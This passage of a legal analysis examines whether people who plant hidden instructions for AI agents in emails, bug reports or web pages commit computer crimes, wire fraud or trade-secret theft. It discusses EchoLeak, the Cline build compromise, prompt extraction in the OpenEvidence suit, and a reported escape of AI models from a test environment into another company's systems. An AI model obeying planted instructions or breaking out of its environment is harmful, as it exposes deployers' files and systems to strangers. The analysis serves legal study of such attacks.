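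The court drew on trespass law, under which deceit invalidates consent only if it causes a mistake about the essential nature of the intrusion. Someone who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who hides his identity to get a table is not, because the restaurant meant to admit a diner and he is one. Kerr cites similar decisions about burglars who enter homes by deceit, though he stresses that the law protects homes more strictly than other places.

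Planting instructions resembles posing as a meter reader to get into a house. A company that accepts email from strangers expects some of them to lie to its staff, but it hasn't agreed to let them go through its files.

*Theofel* has two weaknesses as a precedent here. First, its ruling on consent concerned the Stored Communications Act, a separate federal law that protects stored messages. The court also revived a CFAA claim, but that ruling was about who may sue. Second, a person at the provider decided to release the email, whereas nobody at the company makes a decision when its agent opens a file. The case is useful mainly against an attacker who relies on the agent's apparent consent, because even a person's consent would not have protected him if he got it by this kind of deception.

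### Commands sent through an open form

Lawyers writing about AI most often draw a comparison to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Kerr regards the attack as plainly unauthorized, even though the form is open to everybody and the attacker uses an ordinary browser. The site's owner invites visitors to request pages, but a misconfigured server lets the attacker run commands on a private database. Kerr compares this to climbing into a shop through a window, which the shopkeeper does not permit by leaving it open.

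Khanna cites this passage with approval, but it is hard to reconcile with the gap he describes. In SQL injection, the program behind a web form also has valid credentials for the database, and it stays within the access they give when it runs the attacker's command. The attacker also only sends text through a channel he is allowed to use. If those facts do not make SQL injection lawful, they should not by themselves make planted instructions lawful.

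Kerr's reasoning comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris had accounts on early internet computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which let him send mail to other computers and look up information about their users. His worm exploited errors in the two programs that provided those services, as well as a feature that let a user of one machine onto another without a password. Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision in his case did not cover. The court disagreed, finding that he had not used the mail and lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function" and that the flaws gave him "a special and unauthorized access route into other computers".

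### The intended function of an inbox

An attacker's lawyer could distinguish these cases by arguing that they involved software errors, whereas the attacker used a feature of the language model. A database that runs a visitor's name as a command is malfunctioning, and a programmer can repair it. But a model that follows an instruction in an email is doing roughly what it always does with text because, as David C explains, it has no boundary between instructions and data.

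The better approach is to look at what the deployer set up the whole system to do. In *Morris*, the court considered the purpose of a mail program and did not ask whether its code could do other things. A company gives its assistant access to incoming mail so that the assistant can find information for an employee. Senders are meant to use that channel to inform or persuade the employee. Searching the company's other files for a sender's benefit is not part of the system's function, even if the model readily does it.

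Some agents are meant to follow instructions from the public. A shop may set one up to handle requests such as a customer's email asking for a copy of an invoice. If the customer asks for someone else's invoice and gets it, the shop may have been careless, and he may even believe he was entitled to it. The access is more clearly unauthorized if the text impersonates the shop's management and demands the whole customer list. It is hard to say exactly where between these two cases access becomes unauthorized.

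To decide whether outsiders were allowed to instruct the agent, a court could look at the deployer's standing instructions, the supplier's documentation and any filter against planted text. Microsoft had such a filter in front of Copilot, so the researchers who got past it with EchoLeak could hardly have thought Microsoft meant emails to command the assistant. Hidden text also suggests bad faith, since honest senders want people to read what they write.

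But the intended-function test can't be enough on its own, or any use of a website that annoyed its owner would be a crime. Kerr himself lists several ways of defeating an owner's wishes that he considers lawful, including finding a web address that the owner hoped nobody would guess, deleting cookies to read more free newspaper articles, and using a program to solve puzzles meant to keep programs out. He calls such obstacles speed bumps, because the page behind them remains open to everyone. The test works best for deciding whether a route into a closed area was legitimate, so it first requires a closed area. *Morris* involved one, because the worm reached computers on which its author had no account.

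### Scholarship on direct injection

Lawyers have written more about direct injection, in which a user types the malicious text into a chatbot himself. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that direct injection can violate the CFAA. He treats a developer's restriction on what its model may produce, such as making it refuse to write malicious software, as a gate in the sense of *Van Buren*. In his view, a prompt crafted to defeat the restriction bypasses that gate. He adds that the user obtains information even if the model composes it on the spot, and that the odd wording of some prompts is evidence of intent.

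He acknowledges that it is hard to say how reliable a model's refusals must be before they count as a barrier rather than one of Kerr's speed bumps, and that courts might have to give more weight to the user's state of mind and the danger of what the user obtained. Kilovaty (2025) develops the argument at length in *Hacking Generative AI*. He classes the conduct as exceeding authorized access because the user reaches parts of the system beyond what its developers authorized, and he would reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful and dangerous injections.

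Kilovaty's claim about gates seems doubtful for an ordinary chatbot, because the user has permission to talk to the model and a forbidden answer is not stored in a closed folder. The argument is stronger for planted instructions, although Kilovaty did not design it for them, because the attacker is an outsider and the files exist behind a login. The prosecutor need not show that the model's resistance to strangers' instructions was a solid barrier, because the relevant barrier is the one around the mailbox. Kilovaty's comparison with SQL injection and his point about evidence of intent also apply to planted instructions.

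*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) is the most direct study of the question. It examines different types of prompt injection under the CFAA. All three researchers had earlier worked on *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which covers attacks on machine-learning systems generally. The 2024 paper opens with an appeal by 23 AI experts for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The experts complained that nobody could be sure how the CFAA applied to platforms such as ChatGPT.

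It also makes sense to distinguish between types of attack when the instructions are planted. The same technique may make a model rude, make it reveal its standing instructions or make it empty a mailbox, but only the last clearly takes something protected by an access control. The concern that testers could be held liable applies only partly here. Someone who plants text for an agent in his own test account has the account holder's permission, but a researcher who tries it on a stranger's agent does not, even if his motives are good.

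### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A court came close to ruling on direct injection in 2025. That February, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit included a CFAA claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a Florida medical provider and used dozens of prompt injections to make the chatbot disclose how it worked. The main target was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model.

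Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller incident, in which Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, had a single 15-minute chat with the chatbot under his own name. It says he entered an invalid US provider number because he is a Canadian doctor and had no US number. Pathway argued that the CFAA did not apply, since anyone could question the chatbot without logging in. It also argued that it had obtained nothing, because the chatbot's answers were all variations on saying that the question was outside its scope. It added that OpenEvidence's own staff had opened Pathway accounts with false credentials.

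Pathway also cited a 2024 finding by the US Copyright Office under the separate law against circumventing copy protection. The Office concluded that hostile prompts are not circumvention because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. A defendant in a planted-instructions case could borrow that reasoning. The Office's description of the text is fair, but similarity of text is a poor guide to authorization, since a thief who types a stolen password sends the same characters as its owner.

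The judge never ruled on the motion. Doximity, an online network for doctors that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October without prejudice, so it can sue again, and said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit. A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled. The Doximity case also includes a CFAA claim, but Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) lists no ruling up to November 2025. In September 2026, Bush and Gray still described it only as an early example of how such claims may be litigated.

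Neither of Pathway's main defences would help much if an attacker took files from a mailbox, because a mailbox is not open to the public and he would have obtained something. These defences might help someone who planted text on a web page only to see whether a public chatbot would repeat it.

### Three harder examples

Suppose a job applicant adds white text to his CV telling the employer's screening software to rank him first, and it does. He has interfered with the system's intended function, but the employer invited him to submit a CV, and he has not seen the other applications or opened anything closed to him. This is dishonest, and it seems more like lying on the CV than hacking. A charge under § 1030(a)(2) would probably fail simply because that provision requires the offender to obtain information, and he obtained none. It would be a closer case if the text made an agent change a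 stored record from "rejected" to "approved", because the definition of exceeding authorized access includes altering information. Even then, a prosecutor would need a provision that does not require the applicant to have obtained information.

Website owners also plant instructions to keep agents away. Schneier reports in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that researchers at the security firm Tracebit put such text next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud service. In the text, they asked for something that AI developers forbid their models to provide, such as directions for making anthrax spores, and this often made a hacking agent shut down.

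The owner in this example writes on his own system, which the agent visits. He enters no other computer and obtains no information from one, so he needs nobody's authorization, even though he has deliberately made someone else's software misbehave. His position would change if the text told visiting agents to send back their users' files, because owning the page would give him no right to them.

The third example has no attacker. An employee asks her AI assistant for the date of a meeting, and while looking for it, the assistant opens a folder of contracts that she may read but did not ask about. The folder is like Folder Y in Barrett's example, so *Van Buren* protects her. Kerr's test leads to the same result if the assistant is her tool, because the access is then hers. A human assistant who went through the contracts out of curiosity would be acting outside his authority, but software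 has no purposes of its own.

If the attacker used planted text to make the assistant open the folder, the access would be unauthorized. The log would look the same, because it does not record who caused the access.

Deployers sometimes give an agent wider permissions than the employee it serves has. If she uses it to fetch a salary file she isn't allowed to open, she is exploiting a confused deputy, and the agent's valid credentials should not protect her any more than they protect a stranger who does the same.

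### Authorization in the three cases

In Case A, the outsider has permission to email the employee but not to read her files. If a court accepts that he accessed the files through the assistant, it should readily find the access unauthorized. He might argue that he had some access to the company's systems because its mail server accepted his message. That would only move his conduct from "without authorization" to "exceeds authorized access", and § 1030(a)(2) covers both. In EchoLeak, Copilot may already have retrieved the files for the employee, which makes it harder to prove a separate entry by the attacker but doesn't give him permission to read them.

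The choice between the two phrases matters more in Case B because two of the damage offences, § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C), apply only to access without authorization. The attacker would argue that he had permission to file a bug report and at most exceeded it. Morris made the same argument and lost, because his worm reached machines he had no right to use. The public likewise has no account on the build server.

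The defendant in Case B also has a better defence based on intended function. Bug reports often include steps for reproducing the fault, and a company may want its agent to carry them out. If a report's steps include installing a package and the agent installs it, the system has worked as planned. The prosecutor would then have to rely on deception, much as in *Theofel*, because the company agreed to test a bug but its agent installed an intruder's program.

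At Cline, any GitHub user could start a process in which Claude could run commands, so an intruder who did this might claim that the company had invited him to. Such an invitation would not cover tampering with the stored files that the nightly publishing job relied on. The tampering resembles the worm's use of machines that trusted one another. The later use of a stolen publishing token is an even easier case, and on Kerr's account it is no different from using a stolen password.

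In Case C, the password works, but the third company never issued it to the firm, the analyst or the agent's supplier. Kerr compares such a password to a house key found in the street, which opens the door but gives the finder no right to go in. Khanna's second step therefore fails, and the entry is unauthorized whichever of the three a court regards as having accessed the system. The firm would have to defend itself by showing that it did not intend the entry.

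The exception is an attacker who put his own password in the text, perhaps because he works for the third company and wants the login to come from somewhere else. If his account allows him to read the customer records, he is authorized to access them, and the agent is using his login on his behalf. *Van Buren* would then protect him from a charge under § 1030(a)(2), however bad his reasons for copying the records.

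## Offences that do not depend on entry: harmful transmissions and fraud

When an AI agent broke into the computer, it can be hard to prove who accessed it and whether that person had permission. A prosecutor can avoid both questions by charging § 1030(a)(5)(A), which does not require the defendant to have accessed a computer. It punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization to a protected computer. But the prosecutor must prove damage, and the statutory definition of damage excludes most thefts of data.

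In the intrusion offences, "without authorization" describes the access, but in the harmful transmission offence it describes the damage. An attacker's freedom to send an email or file a bug report is therefore not a defence by itself, because somebody must also have permitted the damage.

### Pulte Homes and the open inbox

A labour dispute shows the difference between a harmful transmission and unauthorized access. In September 2009 the home builder Pulte fired a construction worker, and the Laborers' International Union responded with thousands of phone calls and emails, hiring an automatic dialling service and urging its members to write to three executives. The emails overloaded Pulte's system, so staff could not reach their business mail. Pulte sued under the CFAA, alleging both.

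In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), Judge Deborah Cook, writing for the Sixth Circuit, reinstated Pulte's transmission claim against the union. In her view, a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system" or reduces the owner's ability to use data or a system. She rejected the access claim because anyone could call or email Pulte without a password. At most, the union had exceeded its authorized access, which is not enough under § 1030(a)(5)(B) or (C).

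An attacker could cite that second ruling, but it concerned only the inbox and would not help him against a transmission charge.

The transmission ruling is also a limited precedent. Cook was deciding only whether Pulte's allegations, if true, stated a claim, and she assumed the messages were transmissions because the union did not dispute it. Unlike a single planted paragraph, which does harm through its content, the union's messages did harm through their volume.

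### Whether prose counts as a transmission

Khanna questions whether natural language is a "program, information, code, or command". An email is plainly information in the ordinary sense. A defence lawyer could argue that the neighbouring words and the rule of lenity limit "information" to material that a computer processes, but planted text would probably still qualify because the agent processes it. A sentence that makes an agent install a package has the same effect as an installation command typed by a programmer.

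The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Mitra* (2005), which Cook cites, offers some support. The court upheld a transmission conviction because data the defendant sent had disrupted the computer that allocated emergency radio channels, and it did not need to find that he had sent software.

Even when text is judged by its function, the intent requirement limits which writing can lead to liability. A security researcher who quotes an attack in a blog post is safe if an agent reads the post and obeys it, because he did not mean to cause damage. Cook interpreted "intentionally" as requiring a conscious purpose to cause damage, but not perfect knowledge of the consequences.

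In Case B, the prosecutor may not need to rely on the prose, because the agent downloads the attacker's program to the build server. If the attacker caused that download, he literally caused the transmission of a program.

### Emails sent and pages fetched

Khanna also doubts that someone who posts text on a web page has caused a transmission to a protected computer. An email is a straightforward case because the attacker addresses it to the victim. A web page reaches the agent only when the agent requests it, and the page's author may not know that the agent exists.

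The statute's official text on GovInfo helps the prosecutor more than Khanna suggests. The phrase "to a protected computer" follows "damage", so the damage must affect a protected computer, but the provision does not specify where the transmission must go. The attacker transmits information when he uploads the page to a web host, and he arguably causes a second transmission when the host sends the page to the agent.

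Judge Richard Posner (2006), in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin*, took a similarly relaxed view of how a transmission happens. Citrin, an employee leaving to start his own business, loaded a secure-erasure program onto his company laptop and destroyed its files. The complaint did not specify whether he had downloaded the program or copied it from a disk, and Posner thought it made no difference. But he warned that treating every keystroke as a transmission might stretch the statute too far.

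That limit clearly does not exclude a page sent over the internet. It would also be odd to exempt a page that infects visitors' computers with a virus merely because the visitors requested the page. The attacker can still point out that Citrin installed the program himself, while the attacker relied on somebody else's agent to act. But that is an argument about whether the agent's choice breaks the causal chain, which is a separate question.

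### Damage when data is only copied

The CFAA's definition of "damage" covers harm to the integrity or availability of data but not to its confidentiality, which security engineers usually also try to protect. Copying a secret file is therefore not damage if the file remains intact and usable.

The Seventh Circuit applied the definition this way in a dispute over land records. LPS, a real estate data company, paid 82 counties for unlimited access to their records through software made by Fidlar. It then wrote its own program to download the records in bulk without sending the tracking messages that some counties used to charge for printing. Judge Joel Flaum (2016), in *Fidlar Technologies v. LPS Real Estate Data Solutions, Inc*, found no damage because LPS had not altered anything on the servers or disrupted anyone's service. Fidlar objected that its tracking had not worked as intended, but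 Flaum held that Congress was concerned with actual disruptions.

Case A looks much the same. After the theft, the employee's mailbox contains the same messages and works as before. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker impaired the assistant itself, since the definition includes "a program" and this one stopped working as its owner intended. Cook's phrase about weakening a sound system gives this argument some support. But the argument is hard to reconcile with *Fidlar*, and it would make almost every successful planted instruction count as damage. It is stronger if the agent stores the planted text in its memory, because the attacker has then altered data that affects later tasks.

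Case B fits the definition well, because the company can no longer trust the software it assembles on the build server once an intruder's program is there. Even a legitimate program such as OpenClaw, which the Cline update installed, arguably makes a machine less sound if the machine's owner did not want it, though the intruder might deny intending to cause damage.

A first offence under (a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of six listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to at least ten computers within a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year. With roughly 4,000 reported downloads, the Cline update would meet the ten-computer threshold if each installation counted as damage. The statute also covers attempts, so prosecutors can charge someone who plants a command to delete backups even if no agent carries it out.

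In Case C, altering or deleting the third company's customer records would be damage, but copying them is not. On the reading above, it would not matter that the attacker's text went only to the firm's agent while the damage occurred at the third company.

### Can a machine be defrauded?

If the attacker has only copied data, a prosecutor may consider a fraud charge. Computer fraud under § 1030(a)(4) still raises the dispute over who accessed the computer, and the prosecutor must also prove intent to defraud. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years in prison. A prosecutor can often seek the same maximum under § 1030(a)(2), without proving fraud, if the attacker acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.

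Flaum defined intent to defraud as a specific intent to "deceive or cheat", usually for financial gain. A jury may infer it from a scheme calculated to deceive "persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension". An attacker who plants instructions in white text on a white background hopes nobody will see them, so they are not meant to persuade any person. A post about the case on Eric Goldman's blog, *Using Scraper to Harvest Records Isn’t Fraudulent Access Under CFAA*, raises the question of whether access by an automated device can be fraudulent in the usual sense. The device in that case was the defendant's own program. With planted instructions, the device is what the attacker deceives, which raises a different doubt.

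The prosecutor has two reasonable replies. First, a person can cheat a company without deceiving its software, and the Senate report that Flaum quotes describes (a)(4) as aimed at theft by computer. Second, the attacker does deceive people by hiding his text, since the company goes on trusting an assistant that is working for someone else. Flaum counted it in LPS's favour that it had not concealed its program and that every request carried its identifier, so hiding the instructions would count against the attacker.

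Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343) covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences using interstate communications, whether or not anyone accesses a computer. The usual maximum sentence is 20 years. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was property, so the files in Case A may also qualify as property.

The falsehood is harder to establish. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court required it to be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision-maker it is addressed to. An instruction to send files to an address is neither true nor false. An instruction falsely attributed to the company's IT department does contain a falsehood, but the decision-maker it influences may be only a language model.

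*SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) was a Second Circuit securities case about a hacker accused of obtaining a company's earnings report before its release. The court considered it deceptive to misrepresent one's identity to get at protected information, but it was less sure whether exploiting a weakness in computer code was deceptive or mere theft.

By analogy, a wire fraud charge is stronger when planted text impersonates someone with authority than when it works simply because the model obeys commands. Case C is a good candidate for the charge because the agent presents someone else's password. The attacker in Case C might also be charged under § 1030(a)(6) with trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, though it is unclear whether putting a password on a page for an agent to use counts as transferring it to another person.

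### Trade-secret claims

A company that loses valuable designs or plans can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It must show that the attacker acquired a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. Theft and espionage do not require deceiving anyone, so whether a machine can be defrauded matters less here.

Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, argue that courts should treat prompt injection as improper even when it breaks no other law. They rely on *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), a case about photographers who flew over a half-built chemical plant. The photographers did not trespass, but the Fifth Circuit found that their conduct fell below accepted standards of commercial morality. Bush and Gray are mainly concerned with competitors who question a chatbot directly, but their argument applies more easily to an outsider who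 uses a hidden email to empty a mailbox.

Secrecy is the element most in doubt. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and a defendant will argue that a company did not if it let one assistant read both its secret designs and email from strangers. According to Bush and Gray, OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim against Doximity after Doximity argued that any member of the public could get the information by asking the chatbot. Files behind a login are better protected than information anyone can get from a chatbot. But much of what a mailbox contains, such as staff members' personal details, is not a trade secret.

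### Suing the attacker under the CFAA

Most victims who sue under § 1030(g) will have to meet the $5,000 loss threshold. The threshold does not apply if the conduct interfered with medical care, caused physical injury, threatened public health or safety, or damaged certain government computers. A hospital could therefore sue over altered treatment records even if its losses were smaller. Damage to ten or more computers can increase a criminal sentence but is not enough on its own for a civil suit.

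Courts disagree about what counts as loss. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Chatham Financial Corp. v. Milhaus, LLC and Pillar Markets Inc*, explains that some allow only the costs of finding and repairing damage to a computer, while others also allow some costs of responding to an intrusion that caused no damage. Even the latter require a connection to technological harm. Chatham alleged that a customer obtained a login for a rival's employee by giving him one of the customer's own email addresses. Bibas dismissed the CFAA claims because Chatham had not tied its investigation costs to any technological harm, but he let part of its trade-secret claim proceed.

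The District of Delaware's *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025) shows how a large company can miss the threshold. Ryanair claimed about $177,000 in losses, including $9,912 for online identity checks that it had charged to customers. Another $112,000 was for customer service, and Judge Bryson found its connection to technological harm unclear. Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

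The jury instructions in that case are a guide for a victim in Case A. Under them, the victim could count the cost of investigating how the intruder got in, but not the cost of finding out how he exploited the information commercially. A company should therefore keep separate records of the two costs. In Case B, the cost of cleaning the build server and restoring its software should count even in the stricter courts.

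The statute can apply to an attacker abroad. Bryson held that it applies to foreign computers whose use affects US commerce, even in a dispute between two European companies. But the victim still has to identify someone to sue, and nobody has publicly done so in the Cline case.

| Charge or claim against the attacker | Case A: files leave a mailbox | Case B: program runs on a build server | Case C: third company's system entered |
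|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access, § 1030(a)(2) | Possible if the attacker counts as the one who accessed the files | Strong if the program obtains information | Strong if the access is attributed to the attacker, unless he used his own valid login |
| Harmful transmission, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Weak, because copying is not damage | Strong, if he intended damage | Weak unless the agent alters or deletes records |
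| Computer fraud, § 1030(a)(4) | Possible; access and intent to defraud in doubt | Possible if he obtains something of value by fraud | Possible; attribution of the access in doubt |
| Wire fraud, § 1343 | Possible, especially if the text impersonates someone | Depends on a false statement and on what he sought to obtain | Stronger, because the agent presents another person's password |
| Trade-secret claim | Good for secret business files; reasonable protection in doubt | Only if he takes secret code or plans | Possible if the customer records qualify |
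| Civil action, § 1030(g) | Needs an underlying violation; loss is disputed | Strong once repair costs reach $5,000 | Needs an underlying violation and response costs tied to technological harm |

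## The attacker's intent and the chain of causation through the agent

Every criminal charge in the table above requires a guilty state of mind, and the prosecutor must also prove that the attacker caused what the agent did. The attacker may have written one paragraph and left it on a web page months before an agent at a company he has never heard of reads it. His lawyer can argue that the agent broke into the computer, that it might have refused, and that the attacker had no particular victim in mind. Courts have heard similar arguments for centuries from defendants who got someone else to carry out their crimes, so many of the useful precedents are poisoning and theft cases.

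### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

If a person commits a crime by using someone who has no guilty mind, the law treats him as having committed it himself. Lawyers call the person being used an innocent agent, a term that predates AI. The treatise chapter *Accomplice Liability* gives the example of a man who asks an acquaintance to fetch a mower from a neighbour's lawn, falsely claiming to own it. The man who lied is guilty of theft, but the acquaintance is not, because he doesn't intend to steal.

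The rule also covers animals, so a man who trains his dog to bring him the neighbour's newspaper every morning is guilty of stealing it. The chapter compares the dog to a gun, since nobody would call a gun the murderer and the person who fired it an accomplice.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this needs a special doctrine. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, defended treating the instigator as the perpetrator rather than as an accessory to an act that was not a crime. A reply, *Common Sense, Innocent Agency and Causation*, objected that the version of the doctrine in England's draft criminal code stretched words far beyond their natural meaning. An attacker would make much the same objection to the claim that he "accessed" a mailbox.

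The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has applied the doctrine of innocent agency to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes his model, in which an AI program can be an innocent agent, like a child or an animal, and the perpetrator is the programmer or the user. A stranger who plants instructions is neither. But the traditional rule depends on who used the intermediary with criminal intent, and that person doesn't need to own the intermediary or have any right to command it.

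Krook (2026) argues more pessimistically in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent cannot have criminal intent and the people around it cannot predict what it will do. He lists prompt injection by a third party among the causes. That seems the least worrying of his examples, because the attacker wanted the crime to happen, even if the police never find him.

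### Section 2(b) and the missing human

Federal law covers crimes committed through others in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which makes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence had it been "directly performed by him or another". Prosecutors already combine § 2 with computer charges. For example, the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) in a Virginia case unrelated to planted instructions cites it alongside § 1030(a)(2).

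Section 2(b) doesn't specify who or what must perform the act. The revision notes in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011) explain that it covers someone who causes part of an offence through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". An instrumentality can naturally be a thing, so the notes support applying § 2(b) when software performs the act.

A defence lawyer could reply that courts normally speak of causing another person to act, whereas in Case A no other person opened the files. In a Ninth Circuit case cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), the defendant got a state licensing office to issue a fraudulent licence. The court thought it irrelevant whether the official who produced it shared his intent or was "merely an innocent pawn". The Model Penal Code, a model statute for the states, also refers to "the conduct of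 another person", according to the treatise's section on the *Model Penal Code*.

This reply does little to help the attacker. If § 2(b) does not apply because the agent is a thing, the attacker used a thing to commit the crime and is liable for his own conduct in the ordinary way. The prosecutor can present both theories to the jury.

The wording of § 2(b) also helps the prosecutor on authorization. An outsider who opened the employee's files himself would plainly commit an offence, so the assistant's permission to open them should not matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that the combined acts of the defendant and the intermediary must still amount to an offence, and the defence would argue that an email plus a permitted search does not. The prosecutor's reading is better because it gives effect to the words "by him", but a court would have to adopt it.

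Some crimes are harder to commit through another person. For example, only a witness under oath can commit perjury, so it is doubtful whether someone who tricks a witness into giving false testimony has committed it. The CFAA's intrusion offences apply to "whoever" accesses a computer, so they don't raise this difficulty.

Under section 2(b), the attacker must have the state of mind that the underlying offence requires, and he must purposely cause the intermediary to do the act. It is no defence that he thought it was legal to get someone's files by giving instructions to an AI agent, unless the underlying offence requires him to know that the act is a crime.

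### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

Khanna raises a further doubt because the causal chain runs through "the agent's autonomous decision-making". Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* points out that models often respond differently to the same input. One agent may therefore obey a planted paragraph that another ignores. Vendors also train their models to refuse such instructions. The attacker could argue that he only made a suggestion and the agent decided to follow it.

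This argument rests on a rule that Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, traces to an influential 1985 article by Sanford Kadish. Roughly, a person does not commit a crime by causing a result if another agent's voluntary action comes between his conduct and the result. He may still be an accomplice to the crime the other person committed.

English courts apply a similar rule, which the Court of Appeal discusses at length in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). The judgment quotes Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to do something does not cause him to do it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. It also quotes the House of Lords in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), which based the rule on the free will of informed adults of sound mind. The law makes exceptions for children and for people acting under duress, deception or mistake.

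Although an AI agent produces sentences like a person, it counts as an object for the purposes of causation. The rule that an intervening act breaks the chain of causation relieves the first person because a responsible adult has made the later decision. An agent can't be prosecuted, and the Ninth Circuit has called one a tool, so there is no one to take over the attacker's responsibility. An agent's unpredictability makes it an unreliable tool, but the attacker still causes the break-in, just as an arsonist who needs ten matches to start a fire has still started it.

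An older poisoning case supports the same conclusion. In *R v Michael*, as summarized in Legum's case brief, a mother gave poison to a third party and said it would do her child good. The third party left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave it to the mother's child. The court held that the mother had caused the death, even though the poison had reached her child in a way she had not planned. An attacker who emails one employee is in a similar position if a colleague's AI assistant finds the message and obeys it.

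The trained dog is a slightly weaker comparison because it belongs to the thief. An agent targeted with planted instructions belongs to someone else, and its vendor may have trained it to resist strangers. The attacker is more like a thief who whistles for a neighbour's dog to bring him the neighbour's shoes. The dog may well ignore him, but if it brings the shoes, the thief has caused the result he intended.

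Comparing the agent to a deceived employee is riskier for a prosecutor than it seems. In *Field*, the defendant, Field, wanted an older man named Peter Farquhar to die and gave him whisky, which Farquhar drank knowing what it was. An earlier panel of the Court of Appeal had upheld the murder conviction because Farquhar did not know Field's purpose and so had not made an informed choice. In April 2026 the court disagreed and found the conviction unsafe, partly because there was no evidence that Field's deceptions had led Farquhar to drink. It agreed to let the prosecution take the point to the Supreme Court.

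On that approach, a human assistant who knowingly emails a confidential file to a stranger may have made her own choice, even if she doesn't know why he wants it. The result should differ if he got it by pretending to be her manager. Planted text often contains no such lie, only a command to send the file. A prosecutor who treats the agent as an employee may therefore have to prove that it was deceived, and would do better to call it a tool.

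American courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct and whether it was foreseeable. Open Casebook's *The Significance of Resulting Harm* describes foreseeability as little more than a judgment about whether it is fair to hold the defendant responsible. In Case A, the assistant would not have sent the files without the planted text. The attacker wrote that text to make the assistant send them, so he can hardly call the result unforeseeable. Even if the company was careless in giving the assistant so much access, that does not excuse him.

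The objection is stronger when the agent does something the attacker did not ask for. Suppose the text in Case C asks only for a list of a supplier's customers, and the agent guesses a password and breaks into the supplier's system to get it. This is possible in principle. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without direct human instruction. The attacker wanted the list, but that alone doesn't prove he wanted a break-in. The case against him would be much stronger if he had told the agent to get the list by any means necessary.

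### Victims the attacker never chose

An attacker who posts instructions for any agent that reads them may not know whose computer he will reach. The intrusion offences require intentional access to a computer, but not knowledge of who owns it. Robert Morris similarly did not know every machine his worm would enter.

Criminal law can also hold an attacker responsible when he harms the wrong victim. In *R v Saunders* (1573), which Hodder Education's *Transferred malice* summarises, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she gave it to their daughter, who died. The court convicted him of murdering the daughter because his intent to kill his wife transferred to the daughter. Prosecutors would not need that rule against a person who addresses his text to "any AI agent reading this page", since he intends to reach every agent that reads it.

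The attacker must intend to get into something that is not his. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2). The Second Circuit explained in *Morris* that the Senate committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files. Text that makes an agent collect passwords and send them to a stranger's server is good evidence of that intent. A developer who puts the same text on a page to test his own agent, forgetting that other people's agents can find it, has only been careless.

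The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made his access unauthorized. A technical barrier can help prove this even if it failed. The policy notes that when someone violates the statute, "the technology all too often 'permits' the defendant's illegal access". An attacker who knows that a mailbox requires a login would struggle to claim he thought its contents were open to him.

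Morris's main argument concerned damage. He wanted to demonstrate weak security, and he had designed the worm to use little computer time. It normally skipped machines that already had a copy. But administrators could have kept the worm out by making it appear that a copy was already there, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machines, and many of them crashed. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

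The Second Circuit held that the government had to prove that Morris intended the access, but did not have to prove that he intended the damage. The 1984 statute had required a mental element for both, while the 1986 version required one only for the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

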